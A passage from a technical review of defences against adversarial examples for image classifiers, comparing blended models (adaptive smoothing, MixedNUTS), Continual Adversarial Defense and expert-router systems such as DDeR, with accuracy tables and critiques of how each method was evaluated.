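A fixed α is a compromise because the best weight depends on the image. The accurate model should handle clean images, and the robust model should handle images altered to fool the accurate one. If an attack targets only the robust model, the accurate model is again the better choice because the attack has little effect on it. Adaptive smoothing therefore replaces α with a function α(x), computed by a small mixing network.

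Bai and colleagues prove that a suitable function for α exists, assuming that no altered image could have come from two originals of different classes. The proof sets α to 0 where the accurate model is right and to 1 elsewhere. The blend is then right whenever either model is, so it at least matches the accurate model's clean accuracy and the robust model's robust accuracy.

However, the theorem does not show that a network can learn this function. The proof uses the correct label to decide where the accurate model is right, and a system that had the label would not need either model. The assumption is also very strong. If every altered image can belong to only one class, a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists anyway, by the reasoning Yang and colleagues applied to well-separated classes.

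The real mixing network adapts an earlier detector of adversarial images. Attackers had defeated that detector by targeting it and the classifier together, so the new version trains on attacks that try to lower α as well as cause errors. It works as follows:

1. The two classifiers process the image, and their weights stay frozen throughout.
2. The mixing network, a modified ResNet-18, reads internal features from two layers of each classifier and outputs α.
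3. Training penalises wrong answers from the blend, and also penalises values of α that favour the wrong classifier for the type of image.

The second penalty is needed because the robust model has partly memorised its training set. It classified 93.01% of attacked training images correctly, compared with 45.55% of attacked test images. The blend's errors on training images therefore give the mixing network too few examples of the robust model's failures.

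The choice of training attacks greatly affected the results on CIFAR-100. The next table shows the accuracy of one pair of models with three versions of the mixing network. In the gray-box test, the attacker could use the gradients of both classifiers but not those of the mixing network.

| Attacks used to train the mixing network | Clean | Gray-box PGD | White-box PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
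| Gray-box PGD | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% |
| White-box PGD | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% |
| Gradient attacks from AutoAttack | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% |

The robust model alone had 69.17% clean accuracy and 36.98% under AutoAttack. Compared with it, the third version gained almost twelve points on clean images and lost four under attack. Adding an attack component that tried to lower α reduced the third version's robust accuracy only to 32.80%. The first version scored slightly higher than the third in the gray-box test, but did far worse once the attacker could see the mixing network.

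The same approach did less well on CIFAR-10. It raised clean accuracy from 84.92% to 91.51% but lowered robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 53.09% to 42.78%, which is a substantial loss. Later tests with stronger base models went better.

### Reshaping the robust model's confidence

*MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) returns to a fixed weight and instead widens the gap between the robust model's high-confidence and low-confidence predictions. This needs no additional network or training.

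The accurate model's output becomes a plain vote, with probability 1 for its first choice and 0 for everything else. This makes it more decisive on clean images and costs little under attack, because its wrong answers there already have probabilities close to 1. For the robust model, the method

1. rescales the raw scores so that their average is 0 and their variance is 1
2. adds a constant c and flattens low scores towards zero
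3. raises the results to a power p, keeping their signs
4. multiplies them by s and converts them to probabilities.

Raising the scores to a power p widens large leads much more than small ones. With p = 3, scores of 4 and 2 become 64 and 8, so the lead grows from 2 to 56. Scores of 1 and 0.8 become 1 and 0.51, so the lead grows only from 0.2 to 0.49. The reshaping almost never changes the robust model's first choice. On CIFAR-10, for instance, the model's clean accuracy moved from 93.27% to 93.25%.

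A search over 512 combinations, using 1,000 images, picks s, p and c. For each combination, it sets α so that a chosen share of the robust model's correct answers under attack, 98.5% on the CIFAR datasets, have margins above the threshold. It then keeps the combination with the fewest mistakes on clean images above the threshold. The search takes about ten seconds on a laptop, though generating the attacks takes an hour or more on a graphics processor. Even with a weight as high as α = 0.986 on CIFAR-100, the accurate model still matters because the reshaping reduces many small margins to less than the resulting threshold of 0.014.

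This system is hard to test fairly because a plain vote has no useful gradient and the flattened scores have very little. Bai and colleagues therefore built a bypass that gives the attack a smooth substitute to follow. Without the bypass, the attack followed the reshaped scores and robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 42.97%, but the gradient-free part of AutoAttack found 12 vulnerable images that the gradient attacks had missed. With the bypass, robust accuracy fell to 41.80% and the gradient-free part found no additional vulnerable images.

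The table compares both later methods with the robust models they used. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack or its adapted version.

| Method | Dataset | Robust model alone | Blend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-10 | 93.25% / 70.69% | 95.23% / 68.06% |
| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% |
| Adaptive smoothing | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 85.21% / 38.72% |
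| MixedNUTS | CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% |
| MixedNUTS | ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% |

CIFAR-100 gives the clearest comparison because both methods used the same pair of models. Adaptive smoothing gained 2.5 points of clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy it lost, while MixedNUTS gained nine. On 1,000 test images, a plain fixed mixture scored 77.6% clean and 39.9% robust accuracy, compared with 82.8% and 41.6% for MixedNUTS. On CIFAR-10, where robust models are already accurate on clean images, adaptive smoothing lost more robust accuracy than it gained in clean accuracy.

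Some of the clean accuracy comes from extra data. The accurate model used for the CIFAR datasets was pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection, and alone it scored 98.50% on CIFAR-10 and 91.38% on CIFAR-100. The method's ability to use such models is a practical advantage, but it makes comparisons with single robust networks uneven. Model size seems to matter less. In one test, a TRADES network as large as the whole blend did no better than a smaller one.

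### Later tests and the remaining trade-off

Outside researchers have re-tested both methods with stronger attacks. *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 attacks on ten leading CIFAR-10 defences. The robust accuracy of adaptive smoothing fell from 68.06% to 67.07%, the largest drop of the ten, while the others lost less than 0.2 points. On ImageNet, a stronger pair of attacks lowered the robust accuracy of MixedNUTS only from 58.31% to 58.22%.

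The adaptive smoothing results also show that ordinary PGD can overstate a blend's robust accuracy. Adaptive smoothing scored 74.96% under PGD, almost seven points higher than under AutoAttack. For the robust network inside the blend, the difference was less than three points. This is another reason to doubt that the original fixed mixture kept 80% of its robust accuracy.

None of these 17 attacks was designed for blends. AutoAttack overstated the robustness of Ensemble Everything Everywhere, whose accuracy fell much further under the adaptive attacks of Zhang and colleagues. A similar drop is less likely for a blend with a fixed weight, because the margin condition ties its robustness to that of one adversarially trained network. However, the measured margins are only estimates, since a better attack might find smaller ones. Adaptive smoothing has even less protection, because the margin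 condition no longer applies if an attacker pushes α(x) below one half. Its designers suggest setting a minimum for α when a guarantee matters.

A follow-up by Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, applies the same formula to a pair of models that each contain several experts and a router. It keeps α at one half or more and adds a method for training the two models together instead of freezing them. The paper reports that joint training improves both clean and robust accuracy over training the models separately.

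However, the paper's early tests are a reason to be cautious about its robust figures. On CIFAR-10, PGD against a whole undefended model left 52.54% accuracy, but PGD aimed only at the experts left 3.11%. Both attacks altered the input to the same complete model within the same limit, so a competent attack on the whole model should have lowered accuracy at least as much as the attack on the experts. The paper's robust training raised accuracy under PGD from 53.74% to 69.09%, but if the attack is that weak, much of this gain may not be real.

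MixedNUTS still compares well with newer single models. On CIFAR-100, the single network that leads RobustBench is the one MixedNUTS used as its robust model. MixedNUTS is less than a point below that network in robust accuracy and almost eight points above it in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the choice is less clear, because the leading single network is four points above MixedNUTS in robust accuracy and 1.5 points below it in clean accuracy.

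Blending therefore improves the trade-off but does not remove it. Every blend in the table is less robust than its robust model and less accurate on clean images than its accurate model. The trade-off remains because of the overlap in confidence. Even after reshaping, half of the robust model's clean mistakes on CIFAR-100 had margins above the threshold, so the accurate model could not correct them. Lowering α would correct more of these mistakes but would also cause more errors on attacked images.

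The blends also do not learn new attacks once built. There is some evidence that they help against unfamiliar ones, since Bai and colleagues cite a benchmark, OODRobustBench, in which a blend resisted types of attack not used in training better than its robust model did alone. But if a new attack fools the robust model with a large margin, no choice of α above one half restores the correct answer, and the defender has to retrain or replace that model. Replacing it is easy with MixedNUTS, which then needs only a short search for new settings, but a robust model retrained on one attack after another can still forget its earlier defences.

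## Continual Adversarial Defense: a growing defence model beside the original classifier

A blend such as MixedNUTS keeps clean accuracy high but cannot adapt to new attacks. Continual Adversarial Defense (CAD), which dates from 2023 and reached its current form in 2025, adapts by adding a second network, the defence model, beside the original classifier. The original classifier, called the target model, stays unchanged. The defence model gains a new set of outputs for each new attack, and a small gate weights the two networks for each image.

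### Four principles and a limited attacker

CAD's designers think it unrealistic to expect one defence to withstand every attack, so they want a defence that can adapt after it has gone into use. They set four requirements:

1. The system adapts to one new attack after another without catastrophic forgetting.
2. It needs only a few images of each new attack.
3. It uses memory sparingly.
4. It stays accurate on both clean and attacked images.

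The second requirement reflects how a defender would usually meet a new attack. Altered images turn up online, and somebody collects and labels a few of them. In most of the tests, the defender has ten images per class, or 100 images per attack on CIFAR-10 and 1,000 on ImageNet-100. Having only collected images is the harder of the two situations in the 2024 position paper by Dai and colleagues, since the defender cannot generate more.

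CAD's requirements are also looser than those of Dai and colleagues, who judge a defender by union accuracy. "Continual Adversarial Defense" reports accuracy under each attack and the average over the attacks so far.

The gray-box attacker targets only the target model, so the attacked images stay the same whatever the defender does. Because old attacks never adapt to the updated defence, it is much easier to keep defending against them.

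### How the defence model grows

In the first stage, the defender runs PGD against the target model on the whole training set, then trains the defence model on the resulting images for 100 epochs. Both models use WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet-100.

In ordinary adversarial training, new attacks are generated against the network as its weights change. Here the defence model instead learns to classify images that fool a separate target model with fixed weights, which is easier than resisting attacks on itself.

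The first stage also prepares the network for attacks that have not appeared yet. Ordinary training spreads the known classes over the whole space of possible features. Later classes then have to fit into the gaps. CAD borrows a remedy from *Forward Compatible Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2022), a method for learning new classes from a few examples. The defender places additional points, called virtual classes, in the feature space. For an image of class y, training then minimises

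loss(all outputs, y) + γ · loss(all outputs except y, v)

where v is the virtual class with the highest score for that image and γ is a small weight, 0.01 in CAD. The first term makes the correct class the winner. The second makes the virtual class the runner-up, which pushes the other real classes away from it. The real classes become more compact, and the space around the virtual class stays free for later use. The method also blends the internal features of two images and trains the network to assign the blend to a virtual class, as a stand-in for a class that has yet to arrive.

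CAD treats each combination of a class and an attack as a class of its own. With N original classes, numbered from 0, an image of class y under attack i gets the label

y + N · i

PGD is attack 0, so its images keep their ordinary labels. On a dataset with ten classes, an image of class 3 gets label 13 under attack 1 and label 23 under attack 2. To classify a new image, the system takes the index of the highest-scoring output and divides it by N, the number of classes. The remainder is the class, so output 23 means class 3.

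When a new attack appears, the update has four steps:

1. The defender freezes the feature extractor, which is the whole network except its final layer, and adds N outputs to that layer.
2. It relabels the new images and trains the new outputs on them for four epochs.
3. It averages the features of the new images in each class and stores these averages as prototypes.
4. It adjusts the final layer again, using the prototypes of all attacks so far with their labels.

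The training loss has one term for errors on the new images and one for errors on the stored prototypes.

Confusing one attack with another doesn't change the predicted class under this scheme. If an image of class 3 under attack 2 gets label 13 instead of 23, the remainder is still 3. The system also works without information about which attack altered an image, whereas Zhou and Hua assumed that this information would be available.

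The rule discards some information because it uses only the top output. Suppose outputs 3, 13 and 23 have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and output 15 has 0.4. The probabilities for class 3 add up to 0.6, but the rule picks class 5.

The new outputs have their own weights, so training them does not overwrite the weights of the old ones. It can still cause forgetting. An image of class 3 under attack 1 should score highest on output 13, but after the update it might score higher on the new output 25, which means class 5. The stored prototypes are meant to prevent this by representing the old classes during training, so that the new outputs don't score highest in the regions where those classes lie.

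The Gaussian clouds in the 2026 few-shot method can go out of date as the network's features change. CAD avoids this problem by freezing its feature extractor after the first stage, so its prototypes stay valid. But the network learned those features from PGD images alone. If they don't separate the classes well under a later attack, adding outputs can't fully make up for it. Plots of the features suggest that this happens, with the classes forming clear clusters under PGD and increasingly blurred ones under later attacks that use other norms.

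### A gate that trains on random noise

The gate is a small four-layer network, trained once, in the first stage, without real attacks. CAD instead uses self-perturbation, a technique from *Detecting Adversarial Faces Using Only Real Face Self-Perturbations* by Wang, Xian and colleagues (2023). They noticed that a detector trained on FGSM images also caught some images altered by other attacks, and inferred that gradient-based attacks leave similar noise. If so, the right kind of artificial noise could replace examples of all these attacks in training.

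To train the gate, the defender adds random noise to half of the clean images. In one version, every point of the image moves in its own random direction. In the other, blocks of neighbouring points move together. The defender limits the noise to the size that an attacker could use, and the gate learns to tell the noisy images from the untouched ones. Its output then supplies the weights:

combined scores = w₁ · (target model's scores) + w₂ · (defence model's scores)

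For an image that looks clean, w₁ should be large, and for one that looks altered, w₂ should be.

CAD mixes raw scores, which Bai and colleagues avoided in their blends, so a small error in the gate's weights can change the prediction. If a wrong class leads by 20 points in the target model and the correct class leads by 5 in the defence model, weights of 0.05 for the target model and 0.95 for the defence model give the right answer. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 give the wrong one, even though the defence model still has the larger weight.

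Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) provide separate evidence that self-perturbation works on unfamiliar attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, they tested such a detector on ImageNet images altered by an attack it had not trained on, a multi-step version of FGSM with momentum. The detector scored 0.982, meaning it rated a random attacked image as more suspicious than a random clean one 98.2% of the time.

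Unlike that gradient attack, attacks that use a generative model to produce natural-looking changes leave noise concentrated in detailed or conspicuous parts of the picture. The original face detector was also trained on soft-edged patches of colour to detect these attacks, but CAD's gate uses only the point and block noise. The gate might therefore classify an image altered by a generative attack as clean and give most of the weight to the model that the attack was built to fool.

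### Nine attacks under one norm

The first set of experiments uses nine ℓ∞ attacks, with changes to each pixel limited to 4/255 on ImageNet-100 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The first attack is PGD, and the other eight are close relatives that add refinements such as a random start, momentum or averaging over rescaled copies of the image. All nine search the same set of permitted changes, so they are new only in the weaker of the two senses that Dai and colleagues distinguished.

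The table gives clean accuracy, then the range of accuracies over the nine attacks. CAD reached its scores after adapting to each attack. The premium version trains a separate defence model for every attack.

| System | ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target model, undefended | 89.8% / 0.0–0.2% | 96.4% / 0.0–1.3% |
| TRADES | 76.2% / 45.5–49.6% | 84.8% / 55.8–60.2% |
| Adversarial training with diffusion-model images | 75.9% / 64.1–66.2% | 92.4% / 71.7–76.0% |
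| Purification with a score-based model | 74.1% / 71.8–77.2% | 80.5% / 79.1–85.4% |
| CAD | 88.1% / 81.9–83.7% | 95.8% / 93.4–95.4% |
| CAD, premium version | 87.8% / 81.4–84.3% | 96.0% / 94.1–95.7% |

CAD loses 1.7 points of clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 and 0.6 on CIFAR-10, far less than any other defence. It also has by far the highest accuracy under attack, apart from its premium version.

The comparison is uneven, however, because CAD faced a gray-box attacker, while its designers class their tests of the adversarially trained networks as black-box. The baseline scores are also surprisingly low for black-box tests. Images prepared against an undefended network usually do little damage to an adversarially trained one, but the TRADES network fell from 84.8% to 55.8% under PGD. A direct attack would lower accuracy by about as much. In the experiments of Bai and colleagues, a robust network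 with almost the same clean accuracy scored 53.09% under white-box AutoAttack. If the baselines did face something close to a direct attack, much of CAD's lead comes from CAD facing an easier test.

The purification results point to the opposite problem, because on both datasets purification was more accurate under some attacks than on clean images (85.4% compared with 80.5% on CIFAR-10). These attacks evidently did not target the purifier, since an attacker who did could always leave the image unchanged and hold accuracy to the clean level or below.

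Stronger attacks barely reduced CAD's accuracy. Continual Adversarial Defense tests it on a sequence of increasingly strong PGD attacks. CIFAR-10 accuracy was 94.5% at 8/255 and 93.4% at 20/255, and ImageNet-100 accuracy was 83.7% at 4/255 and 82.5% at 16/255. A robust network under direct attack would lose far more accuracy. CAD loses little because a stronger gray-box attack only pushes the target model further towards a wrong answer, and the gate has already reduced that model's influence. The extra noise may even help the gate recognise the image as altered.

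The order of the attacks also made little difference. When the sequence was reversed so that PGD came last, CAD's accuracy ranged from 92.2% to 94.8% on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet-100 it stayed close to 82%, except for one score of 92.4% that is probably a misprint. Introducing three new attacks per stage instead of one lowered accuracy in the fourth stage only slightly, from 94.7% to 92.5%.

### Attacks under different norms

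A second sequence on CIFAR-10 is a harder test because each norm permits a different set of changes. It starts with three ℓ∞ attacks, followed by two each under ℓ2, ℓ1 and ℓ0. OnePixel, one of the ℓ0 attacks, changes up to 50 pixels here despite its name. After each stage, the designers averaged accuracy over all attacks so far. They compared CAD with general continual learning methods, including elastic weight consolidation and the forward-compatible method that supplied CAD's virtual classes.

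| Latest attack | Norm | Elastic weight consolidation | Forward-compatible method | CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | ℓ∞ | 95.5% | 94.5% | 94.5% |
| SNIM | ℓ∞ | 68.2% | 87.2% | 89.1% |
| VNIM | ℓ∞ | 67.0% | 86.4% | 90.5% |
| CW | ℓ2 | 23.7% | 81.5% | 84.1% |
| DeepFool | ℓ2 | 23.6% | 80.9% | 84.8% |
| EAD | ℓ1 | 23.7% | 78.6% | 81.1% |
| EADEN | ℓ1 | 26.9% | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| OnePixel | ℓ0 | 25.9% | 78.2% | 82.8% |
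| SparseFool | ℓ0 | 22.2% | 74.6% | 78.2% |

CAD's average fell from 94.5% to 78.2%, which is much better than elastic weight consolidation but only about three and a half points better than the forward-compatible method. Most of CAD's advantage over older continual learning methods therefore comes from a technique it shares with the forward-compatible method.

An average can fall because the system learned the new attack badly or because it forgot old ones. In the last stage of the table, adding SparseFool lowered the average from 82.8% over eight attacks to 78.2% over nine. The sum of the accuracies therefore rose by only about 41 points, from 662.4 to 703.8. If CAD forgot nothing, its accuracy under SparseFool was about 41%, not far above the undefended model's 29.7%. If it learned SparseFool well, it must have lost a comparable number of points in total on the earlier attacks.

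CAD shows signs of forgetting even between similar attacks. In the first set of experiments, it adapted to SNIM immediately after PGD and reached 95.4% accuracy under SNIM. The mixed sequence starts with the same two attacks, but after SNIM the average accuracy over both is only 89.1%. If CAD learned SNIM equally well both times, its accuracy under PGD must have fallen from 94.5% to about 83%. The scores for the nine ℓ∞ attacks would not show this drop, because each was measured after CAD adapted to that attack, not at the end of the sequence.

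The premium version stayed near 95% throughout the mixed sequence and ended at 95.2%. Its published scores seem to be accuracies under each new attack rather than running averages, but their mean is also about 95%. This version trains a whole new network for every attack, so it does not have to fit new attacks into features learned from PGD. Its gate distributes weight among all of these networks and the target model.

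The premium version has separate networks, gets 1,000 images per class for each new attack instead of ten, and retrains its gate at every stage on clean images and real examples of all the attacks so far. Any of these advantages could explain its 17-point lead over ordinary CAD. But it had almost no lead when all the attacks used the ℓ∞ norm, so the extra data and networks seem to matter mainly when a new attack allows different kinds of changes to the image. This is consistent with the experiments of Dai and colleagues, in which single networks that gained resistance to StAdv lost resistance to ℓ∞ attacks.

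### What the gate and the prototypes each do

Continual Adversarial Defense reports an ablation that removes one component at a time and uses a shorter sequence of four attacks on CIFAR-10, one for each norm. The first four score columns give the average accuracy over the attacks so far, and the last gives clean accuracy.

| System | PGD | CW | EAD | OnePixel | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete CAD | 94.5% | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 95.8% |
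| Without virtual classes | 94.5% | 82.4% | 76.1% | 71.8% | 95.8% |
| Without prototypes | 94.4% | 89.5% | 80.0% | 78.5% | 95.8% |
| Without the gate | 94.5% | 89.9% | 86.6% | 85.3% | 55.9% |

CAD's virtual classes and prototypes, which come from continual learning, retain the defences and so maintain accuracy under attack, but they don't affect clean accuracy. The ensemble's gate raises clean accuracy by 40 points without changing accuracy under attack.

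By the last stage, virtual classes contribute 13.5 points and prototypes 6.8. Virtual classes help immediately, while prototypes make almost no difference until the third attack, when the final layer has twice as many old outputs to protect as it had at the second.

The gate works very well on clean images, where CAD is only 0.6 points less accurate than the target model. If the gate sent each image to only one model and its mistakes fell on random images, misdirecting about 1.5% of clean images would produce that loss. The results on attacked images look even better, and a little suspicious, because including the gate left all four averages the same to a tenth of a point. The gate was trained only on random ℓ∞ noise, yet the sequence included an ℓ2, an ℓ1 and an ℓ0 attack. Either it recognised almost every attacked image, or the designers measured accuracy under attack on the defence model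 alone.

Without the gate, the defence model's accuracy is 55.9% on clean images and averages 85.3% on attacked ones. An adversarially trained network normally does better on clean images. A clean image differs from its PGD version by at most 8/255, yet removing the noise makes the defence model wrong on many more images. The model has evidently learned to classify images with particular kinds of noise, rather than to resist every change of that size.

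One explanation is that the defence model never trains on clean images. Another is that the noise reveals the correct class. PGD uses that class to compute each change to an image, so the change may carry traces of it, and a network that trains on many such images could learn to use those traces to classify the images. In both cases, the protection depends on the attacker continuing to produce the same kinds of noise, which the gray-box setting guarantees.

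A single network that has to handle both clean and attacked images loses much more clean accuracy. In *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, Wang and colleagues also adapt to each attack with ten images per class, but without a separate target model. According to the supplementary materials, their network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 78.06% after five attacks and 74.65% in a sequence of seven, about 18 and 21 points below CAD. The attacks and training differed, so the comparison is only rough. Still, their method was designed partly to protect clean accuracy, and it had the highest clean accuracy of the methods they tested.

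### How few images are enough

Using fewer images of each attack lowered CAD's accuracy surprisingly little. The table shows average accuracy over the four attacks at the end of the short CIFAR-10 sequence.

| Images per class for each new attack | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15 | 85.5% |
| 10 | 85.3% |
| 5 | 84.6% |
| 1 | 83.4% |

With one image per class, the defender adapts to a new attack using ten images in total, and each prototype is the features of a single image. Accuracy falls by less than two points, which suggests that most of the protection comes from the first stage, when the network trains on PGD versions of all 50,000 training images. Later stages mostly adjust the final layer, which takes only a few images. This may also explain why going from ten images per class to 15 barely helps. If the frozen features limit accuracy, more data for the final layer can't raise it.

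CAD's test includes one attacked image of every class, which a real defender might not have. If an attacker alters only pictures of stop signs, the defender collects no attacked images of trucks, so the new output for trucks has no training examples. The older outputs for trucks would remain, but the new outputs for other classes could outscore them on truck images.

The 2026 work on single networks includes a test closer to this situation. Each stage supplied images from only ten randomly chosen classes of the thousand in ImageNet-1K, with zero to ten images per class. The few-shot method ended with 53.18% clean accuracy and between 22.36% and 33.27% under the five attacks. These figures are nine points lower on clean images, and eight to eleven points lower under attack, than in a test with ten images for every class and the attacks in a different order. The clean accuracy of SSEAT, the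 best rival, fell by twelve points. Leaving out most of the classes did considerable damage, but the network kept some resistance to attacks on classes for which it had few or no examples.

The number of classes causes another problem for CAD. Each new attack adds one output per class, so after nine attacks the final layer has 90 outputs on CIFAR-10 and 900 on ImageNet-100. The full ImageNet would need 9,000, most of them trained on ten images each. *Continual Adversarial Defense* acknowledges that accuracy could fall as the classifier expands on large datasets, and leaves the problem to future work.

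### Does the need for updates ever end?

"Continual Adversarial Defense" tested CAD on a long series of simulated attacks to see whether learning from each one could eventually help it resist attacks it had never seen. Performance levelled off as the number of attacks grew, and the paper suggests that CAD could become a lasting defence once it has adapted to a varied enough set of attacks.

How much this means depends on how varied the simulated attacks were. They come from Perturbation Forgery, a method that Wang and colleagues built to train detectors of attacked images. It starts from one known attack, such as FGSM, and proceeds as follows:

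1. It attacks the training images and subtracts the originals, which leaves only the noise.
2. It estimates the average of this noise and its covariance, which records how strongly the values vary and how they vary together.
3. For each batch of images, it shifts the average and the covariance by small random amounts and draws new noise from the result.
4. It confines the noise to conspicuous or detailed parts of each picture, to imitate generative attacks, and adds it to half of the images.

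The justification is a theorem that the noise distributions of all attacks under the same norm lie close together. If so, enough small shifts away from one attack will cover the others, and a detector trained on all the shifted versions will recognise attacks absent from its training data. The detector scored 0.9931 on the unseen momentum attack, slightly better than the 0.982 for self-perturbation.

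The theorem is weaker than it sounds. It assumes that the noise follows a normal distribution, cut off at the attacker's limit, and that the averages and spreads of different attacks are already close. Two distributions count as "close" if the distance between them is below some positive number, but there is no restriction on how large that number can be. Any two attacks with the same ℓ∞ limit meet this definition, because the limit bounds the distance between their noise. A clean image also meets it, since its noise is zero. Closeness in this sense therefore can't explain why a detector separates attacked images from clean ones, so the case for the method depends on its experimental results.

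Simulated noise has two further shortcomings for CAD. First, it is random rather than chosen to fool the target model or the defence model, so a system can adapt to many simulated attacks without facing a difficult one. Second, the simulated attacks are all variations on the same original, so a system that has learned dozens of them would probably gain little from the next, even if it couldn't resist a different kind of attack.

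In the mixed-norm sequence, CAD's average was 81.1%, 82.1% and 82.8% after the sixth, seventh and eighth attacks, but the ninth, SparseFool, lowered it to 78.2%. After the eighth attack, a defender could have wrongly concluded that the average had stabilised.

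## Separate experts for separate attacks, and routers that choose among them

The premium version of CAD avoids overwriting earlier defences by training a separate network for every attack. Other systems apply the same idea with much smaller experts that share most of their network.

During training, the defender knows which attack altered each image, but at test time the system has to choose an expert using only the image.

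The CIFAR-10 experiments of Dai and colleagues give an idea of how accurate the router has to be. A network that trained only on ℓ∞ attacks was about 51% accurate under them, while a network fresh from StAdv training was about 6% accurate under ℓ∞ attacks. Suppose these two are the experts, and the router recognises a share q of the ℓ∞ images. If its mistakes fall on random images, accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks is

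51q + 6(1 − q) per cent

Single networks that also resisted StAdv well reached at most 38%. The two experts beat that only if q is above 0.71.

*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) calls two types of perturbation mutually exclusive if no model can do better than guessing on average across both. This limit also applies to a set of experts with a router, since together they form a model that assigns each image a class. Experts can therefore relieve a conflict caused by too few weights or imperfect training, but not one caused by the images themselves.

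Maini, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbation type categorization for multiple adversarial perturbation robustness*, built an early system of this kind, called PROTECTOR. One classifier identifies the type of perturbation, and another, trained against that type alone, then classifies the image. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, PROTECTOR beat earlier defences by more than 5% on the union of ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, studied experts that all resist the same attack. Each expert uses half the channels of a layer, and a router picks one expert per layer. Ordinary adversarial training of the whole mixture gave 45.57% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 48.12% for a plain network the size of one path through the mixture. Their method, AdvMoE, alternates between training the routers and training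 the experts. It reached 51.83% robust accuracy and 80.15% clean accuracy.

### DDeR: a router for every attack

Dynamic dual-level defence routing (DDeR), from September 2025, uses experts to defend against a sequence of attacks. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions to give matching pictures and text similar features. DDeR freezes CLIP's weights and adds four parts.

**Experts.** Each expert is a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small correction to a large weight matrix W:

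W′ = W + BA

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might be 1,000 by 5 and A might be 5 by 1,000. The expert then has 10,000 weights instead of a million.

DDeR gives each attack its own router, a single layer that scores each expert from the image's features. DDeR keeps the k highest scores, converts them into weights that add up to 1, and uses those weights to combine the experts' outputs. With k = 2, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.73, 0.27 and 0.

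The adversarial sentinel network picks the router. For each attack, it learns an artificial caption made of 16 adjustable vectors and a word for the attack type. CLIP's text model turns each caption into features, and the sentinel chooses the attack whose caption best matches the image.

**Stored statistics.** At each stage the defender has images of the newest attack only, which is a poor basis for learning to tell attacks apart. DDeR therefore stores the mean μ and covariance Σ of the image features for each earlier attack, and draws artificial features from them:

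f = μ + Lz

Here z is a list of draws from a standard normal distribution, and L is a matrix for which LLᵀ = Σ. For a single feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, a draw of z = 1.2 gives an artificial feature value of 2.6. The sentinel trains on these artificial features along with real ones from the new attack. The stored statistics should stay valid because CLIP's weights are frozen, as long as the sentinel uses features that the experts have not altered.

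Only the routers and captions belong to a single attack. The experts serve all of them, so training on a new attack can still damage an old defence. To limit this, DDeR saves the weights of the most active experts and averages them with the newly trained ones:

ψ* = 0.5 ψ_old + 0.5 ψ_new

The averaging undoes half of the change that training makes to an expert's weights. By the approximation of Wang and colleagues, this reduces the harm to an old defence to about a quarter, but the expert also loses half of the change it made for the new attack.

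### DDeR's accuracy on ImageNet-1K

*Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training* tests two main sequences of attacks on ImageNet-1K. One has five attacks (FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and DeepFool), and the other has seven, including three that only query the model. The table gives the range of accuracies across the attacks at the end of each sequence, then clean accuracy. PGD training and AFD, an adversarial training method from 2025, were fine-tuned on the new attacks with self-distillation to reduce forgetting.

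| Method | Five attacks | Clean | Seven attacks | Clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 37.44–46.71% | 60.12% | 40.65–50.58% | 72.13% |
| AFD | 52.03–54.42% | 66.18% | 49.56–53.14% | 72.41% |
| SSEAT | 56.84–59.41% | 61.01% | 54.82–57.65% | 71.52% |
| DDeR | 67.38–69.79% | 70.34% | 60.71–64.14% | 75.92% |

On the shorter sequence, DDeR scores at least nine points higher on every measure than SSEAT, which replays stored images. The absolute scores look too high to have come from a direct attack on the whole system, since the best ImageNet network on RobustBench reaches only 59.68% against attacks half as large.

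DDeR's lead was much smaller when the attacks used different norms. After a sequence of ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks it scored 58.33%, 42.75% and 38.21%, which is one to two points above SSEAT each time, with 76.84% clean accuracy against 73.89%. This is disappointing, because attacks that permit different changes are where separate experts ought to help most. (The paper also gives a union accuracy of 38.21%. For all seven methods in the test, the union figure equals the ℓ1 score exactly, so it is probably just the lowest of the three scores.)

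DDeR also had the highest accuracy under five kinds of alteration that were absent from its training and for which it has no dedicated router. Its lead over the best rival ranged from 0.6 points for JPEG artefacts to nine points for snow. The sentinel evidently selected a usable router for many of these images, though the frozen CLIP features may also have contributed to the accuracy.

The ablation on the five-attack sequence separates the contribution of the sentinel from that of the experts.

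| Version | Mean accuracy under the five attacks | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| Experts with one shared router | 56.8% | 54.5% |
| Experts, a router per attack and the sentinel | 65.5% | 66.5% |
| The same, with stored statistics | 68.6% | 70.3% |

Adding experts raises accuracy by about six points under attack and five on clean images. Choosing among several routers then adds nearly nine points under attack and twelve on clean images. DDeR treats clean images as the first "attack" in the sequence, so the sentinel can presumably send them to a router that suits them. CAD's gate raises clean accuracy in much the same way.

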